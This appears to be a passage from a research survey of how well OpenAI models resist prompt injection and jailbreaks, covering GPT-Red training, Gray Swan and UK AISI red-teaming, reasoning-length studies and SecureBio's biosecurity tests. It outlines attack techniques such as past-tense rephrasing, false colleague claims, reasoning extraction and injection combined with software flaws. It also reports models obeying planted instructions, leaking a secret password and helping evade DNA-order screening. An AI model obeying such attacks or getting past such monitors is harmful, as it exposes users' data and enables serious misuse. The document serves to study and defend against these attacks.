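If the tests stayed the same, the smaller models did not fully share Astra's large improvement. ChatGPT's paying users got GPT-6 Sol, which failed about 14 times as often as Astra on indirect injections. Free users got Luna, which failed about 20 times as often as Astra and slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

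The security company Gray Swan provided a test that did not depend on GPT-Red. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may come from those rather than from training. An 8.5% success rate is still a substantial risk for an agent with access to someone's files or money.

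OpenAI's older injection tests have become too easy to be of much use. One plants attacks in connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. Scores on it rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI reported a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose more slowly on a version with stronger attacks, for search and function-calling, from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped both tests with Astra because recent models' scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. That was clearly true of the connector test, but GPT-5.6 Sol had still failed 9% of the harder test in July.

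Most of the gain on connectors came before GPT-5.3, the first main model OpenAI trained using GPT-Red's predecessors, so they can't have caused it. The later gain on the harder test fits the timing better. But OpenAI compared successive releases, which differ in many other ways, rather than the same model trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks, so it is unclear how much of that gain is due to GPT-Red.

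Another result in the Astra card suggests that the training did not cover everything. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where it had planted instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and Astra never did. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents, but it also fits the company's definition of an indirect injection. The researchers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical failure rate. But it does show that a model can score over 96% in more familiar settings and still do badly in an unfamiliar one.

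### Jailbreaks before GPT-6.2

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that surround the model in its products. The tests therefore measure how well the model itself resists attacks, and a real user would usually face more obstacles.

In the multi-turn tests, an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI reports a worst-case score, in which a model facing $n$ attempts passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding and realistic, since one success may be enough for an attacker, but it also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and the errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would still fail about 63% of the time over 100 attempts. OpenAI warned that scores vary more when the number of attempts is high and called the GPT-5.6 results "directional rather than definitive".

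GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on these tests, even though it was much better at resisting injections. Training against planted instructions therefore seems to have done little to improve resistance to jailbreaks, although other changes to the model could have hidden a benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August release, reports a similar result for an updated ChatGPT version. OpenAI ran those safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. If longer reasoning helps, as the 2025 experiments suggest, the scores may understate how well the model resists jailbreaks at higher settings.

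Progress was clearer with GPT-6 Astra, which beat earlier models on the multi-turn tests. OpenAI had kept the attackers in those tests out of training, and they were quite different from the ones Astra had trained against, so this is better evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's score against GPT-Red. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget.

The Astra card also covers static jailbreaks, a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused most of them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Including prompts from an unfamiliar attacker helps to show that Astra had not just learned one attacker's style.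 However, as with o1's StrongREJECT score, none of the prompts were designed for the model being tested.

### The setback with GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after Astra's. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in his review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance regress in both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He praised the company for reporting the problem plainly and considered it partly fixed.

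OpenAI had described the previous Astra as its most robust frontier model to date, and had tested it against jailbreaks found in earlier periods to make sure that old weaknesses had not returned. The newer, more capable model still lost some of that resistance, so developers have to test for robustness, and perhaps train for it, with each release rather than assume it will carry over.

Changing which requests a model should refuse is also different from making it harder to trick. Moving this refusal boundary to cover more requests leaves an attacker fewer permitted topics to exploit, but the model may be no better at recognising a disguised request. It may also turn away more people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as security researchers. The change probably did make the models stricter, since SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version rarely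 refused one set of biology requests and an updated version refused them all.

OpenAI made the same distinction when it introduced GPT-Red. "A model that does less is naturally harder to attack," the company wrote, adding that this was not useful robustness. By that standard, fewer successful jailbreaks after the adjustment would count as progress only if GPT-6.2 still answered the legitimate requests that its predecessor answered.

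## What have outside researchers found?

Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's claim that longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. They found that it helped other companies' models resist planted instructions but didn't help them refuse harmful requests, and that it could make models less robust when an attacker could see the reasoning. Researchers who attacked OpenAI's own released models saw improvements but kept finding ways past their safeguards.

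### Longer reasoning in open models

Zaremba and colleagues had tested only OpenAI's models. Wu and colleagues tried the same idea on 12 openly available reasoning models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and set limits on reasoning length that ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. If it was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

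The researchers replicated the benefit against prompt injection. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest reasoning limit and about 75% at the highest. The researchers also tested prompt extraction, in which a user tries to get a secret out of the system message. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

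OpenAI's experiments had produced a similar split, and Wu and colleagues also suggest that it occurs because harmful requests are ambiguous. Their injection and extraction prompts, however, told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect. The agreement is good evidence for the original claim because Wu and colleagues used different models, different attacks and a different way of lengthening the reasoning. But these attacks came from existing datasets, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

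### When the attacker can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, but many open models display it. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that counted an attack as successful if forbidden text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer. Longer reasoning made all three kinds of attack more successful by this measure. For one version of DeepSeek R1, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

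The researchers explain this with the same arithmetic that applies to repeated attacks. If each new token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one such token in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ were 1 in 10,000, this would be about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The real risk varies from token to token, but the total can only grow, because a model can't take back text the attacker has already seen.

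How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, and instructions for doing something dangerous are as usable there as in the answer. But someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change what the model finally does, and the model may mention the instruction in its reasoning and then reject it. The fall from 90% to below 20% therefore overstates the practical danger of injections, as the researchers acknowledge.

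Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Newer models call tools while they reason, so a prompt injection can cause harm before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its token limit rose from 100 to 8,000. This was only a proof of concept, because the model had no real tools and just wrote out the calls. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a Gray Swan contest, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

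### Which models gain most from extra computation

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, longer reasoning did little to protect models against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, mostly by researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, offers an explanation called the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis". It holds that extra computation protects a model more when the parts of the attacked input resemble its training data. Reasoning helps a model follow its instructions, including instructions to resist an attack, but not if the attack has distorted the input so badly that the model can't follow instructions about it. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, so it should make extra computation more effective.

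The researchers compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text. They asked each one about the shape, colour or texture of an object in a photograph. An attacker with full access to the model's parameters adjusted the pixels step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. As a defence, the researchers told the model to trust a written description of the object over the image. These models do not reason at length, so the researchers added computation by repeating the description.

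The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range.

| Adversarial training | No instruction | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Only the heavily trained model gained much. When the researchers allowed changes a quarter as large, the lightly trained model seemed to benefit too. The average rose from 18.8 steps to 27.2, although the margins of error were wide. That fits the hypothesis, since smaller changes leave an image closer to the training data.

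The table is better evidence about the effect of the instruction than about the effect of the amount of computation. Two-thirds of the heavily trained model's gain came from simply including the instruction. Repeating a sentence is a poor substitute for reasoning, and repeating the description added another 12 steps, about one standard error if the two sets of results are independent.

In a second experiment, the models actually reasoned about the same 200 altered pictures OpenAI had used. Thinking step by step raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one, and from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained one. The researchers counted only the last two gains as statistically significant. The difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is just six pictures, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But the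 model without adversarial training gained 12.5 points on unaltered versions of the pictures, about twice as much as on the altered ones, while the trained models gained about the same on both. Two much larger models without adversarial training also gained less on altered pictures, so size does not explain the pattern.

The test closest to OpenAI's own used a reasoning model built on gpt-oss-20b, a language model OpenAI released openly. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the reasoning model significantly more robust only after the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.

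Adversarial training made LLaVA less accurate on unaltered pictures. Without step-by-step reasoning, both trained versions labelled about 62% of them correctly, compared with 69.5% for the untrained version. The study used mostly small models and attacks on images, so it is uncertain how far the hypothesis applies to text attacks on ChatGPT. If it does apply, training against GPT-Red should make longer reasoning more useful. OpenAI could check this by repeating its 2025 experiments on one model before and after that training.

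### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, after relaxing some safeguards outside the models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

On a version of StrongREJECT, o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models. But OpenAI staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automated grader accounted for most of the gap. The grader handled blunt refusals well but often marked responses as harmful when they politely steered the user towards something legitimate, and the Claude models gave more responses of this kind. The models did differ on requests rephrased in the past tense, a technique that had worked on o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024. It was the most effective technique against Claude,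 while o3 mostly resisted it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, did clearly worse than all the reasoning models.

More surprisingly, Claude did better on the maths-tutor test with reasoning turned off, and Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did very well with reasoning, so its effect seems to depend on how a developer has trained the model to use it. Of the two best performers, Sonnet was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had changed, while o3 was more likely to give way to an appeal to authority or a good cause. The most effective prompt, a calm, plausible claim to be a colleague, worked on all but one of the models.

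In a test of whether models could keep a password secret, Claude Opus 4 once identified the trick in its reasoning and concluded that it should reveal nothing, but still included the password in its answer. Longer reasoning can't prevent this if the model doesn't act on its conclusion. The Claude models were otherwise strong at protecting secrets, and slightly better than o3 at following the system message when a user contradicted it. However, OpenAI's red-teamers had written those contradictions to defeat OpenAI's models, which probably helped Claude.

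According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over many turns of conversation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The o4-mini result is the most informative because o4-mini is a reasoning model and had done well on OpenAI's jailbreak test. A model can resist known tricks and still help with a harmful request made during a long conversation.

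OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched its own priorities. It added that GPT-5, released shortly before the two companies published their results, was significantly better in this area, partly because of its safe-completions training.

### The search for universal jailbreaks

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so someone can rely on it throughout a long harmful project. UK AISI's targets included the model's own refusals and the system-level safeguards, meaning the classifiers and monitors around the model.

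OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes repeated rounds of testing in which UK AISI attacked prototypes and OpenAI then strengthened them. The testing continued through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including unpublished details of the safeguards and access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI had also switched off its system for banning accounts.

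By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger.

Other people attacked GPT-5's biological safeguards before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how much effort they needed.

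| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses, but no jailbreak that got high-quality output past every layer |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports, using six distinct jailbreaks |
| 19 biology specialists hired by OpenAI | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, of which 3 gave practically useful information |

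The specialists produced three useful results, about one for every 127 hours of work, and OpenAI believes its output monitor would have blocked all three. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about every genuine jailbreak in a sample of 60 from Gray Swan. But on a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable.

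The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it could attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, by combining two ordinary software flaws with a prompt injection. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI had at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

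The wider industry has also made progress. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the more resistant one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. That figure applied only to certain kinds of harmful request, and the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the time a human expert needs to jailbreak a system will be a less useful measure of its safety.

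The security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The earlier tests of GPT-5 concerned biology, so comparing the two sets of results does not show that safeguards have weakened. Although OpenAI mitigated the reported attacks, others may remain, especially since every round of testing uncovered at least one.

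OpenAI says it had already strengthened GPT-5.6's system-level safeguards, partly by adding classifiers that check the model's internal activity for cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals and into safeguards that assess several conversations together. As of late October 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no test of Astra's safeguards.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

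SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied versions with different safeguards, which let SecureBio separate the model's own refusals from the effect of the classifiers around it. One benchmark consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% of these requests. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them under the same conditions.

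The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and helped with the rest of the task. SecureBio considered this less risky than full cooperation but warned that a user could apply the same help to dangerous material. The model was also good at the task. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the benchmark, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. The updated model refused every request with classifiers off. In versions with the full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would not have seen the weakness.

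The repair was fast and SecureBio retested it, but with the same benchmark that had exposed the problem. That benchmark measures refusals rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

### Disagreement over the record

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes his team's tests with most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI. The team had jailbroken every frontier model it tried, but Davies says safety work had made the attacks much harder. He attributes the improvement to dedicated engineering rather than to more intelligent models. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (an R² of 0.097).

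OpenAI mainly argues that no single layer of protection has to be perfect. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it says the safeguards around the model make harmful help much harder to get. The GPT-5 results support this, since the monitor would have stopped the most serious jailbreaks that testers found. SecureBio objects that attackers may get past the classifiers and that OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals remain an important protection.

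Account bans, another part of the defence, matter most against a person who needs many attempts and least against someone who can develop an attack elsewhere or spread attempts over several accounts. UK AISI's testers faced no bans but had limited time, whereas the public can keep trying for as long as a model is available.

Davies also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, which is another reason not to treat a high score on a static benchmark as evidence that a model can resist adaptive attacks.
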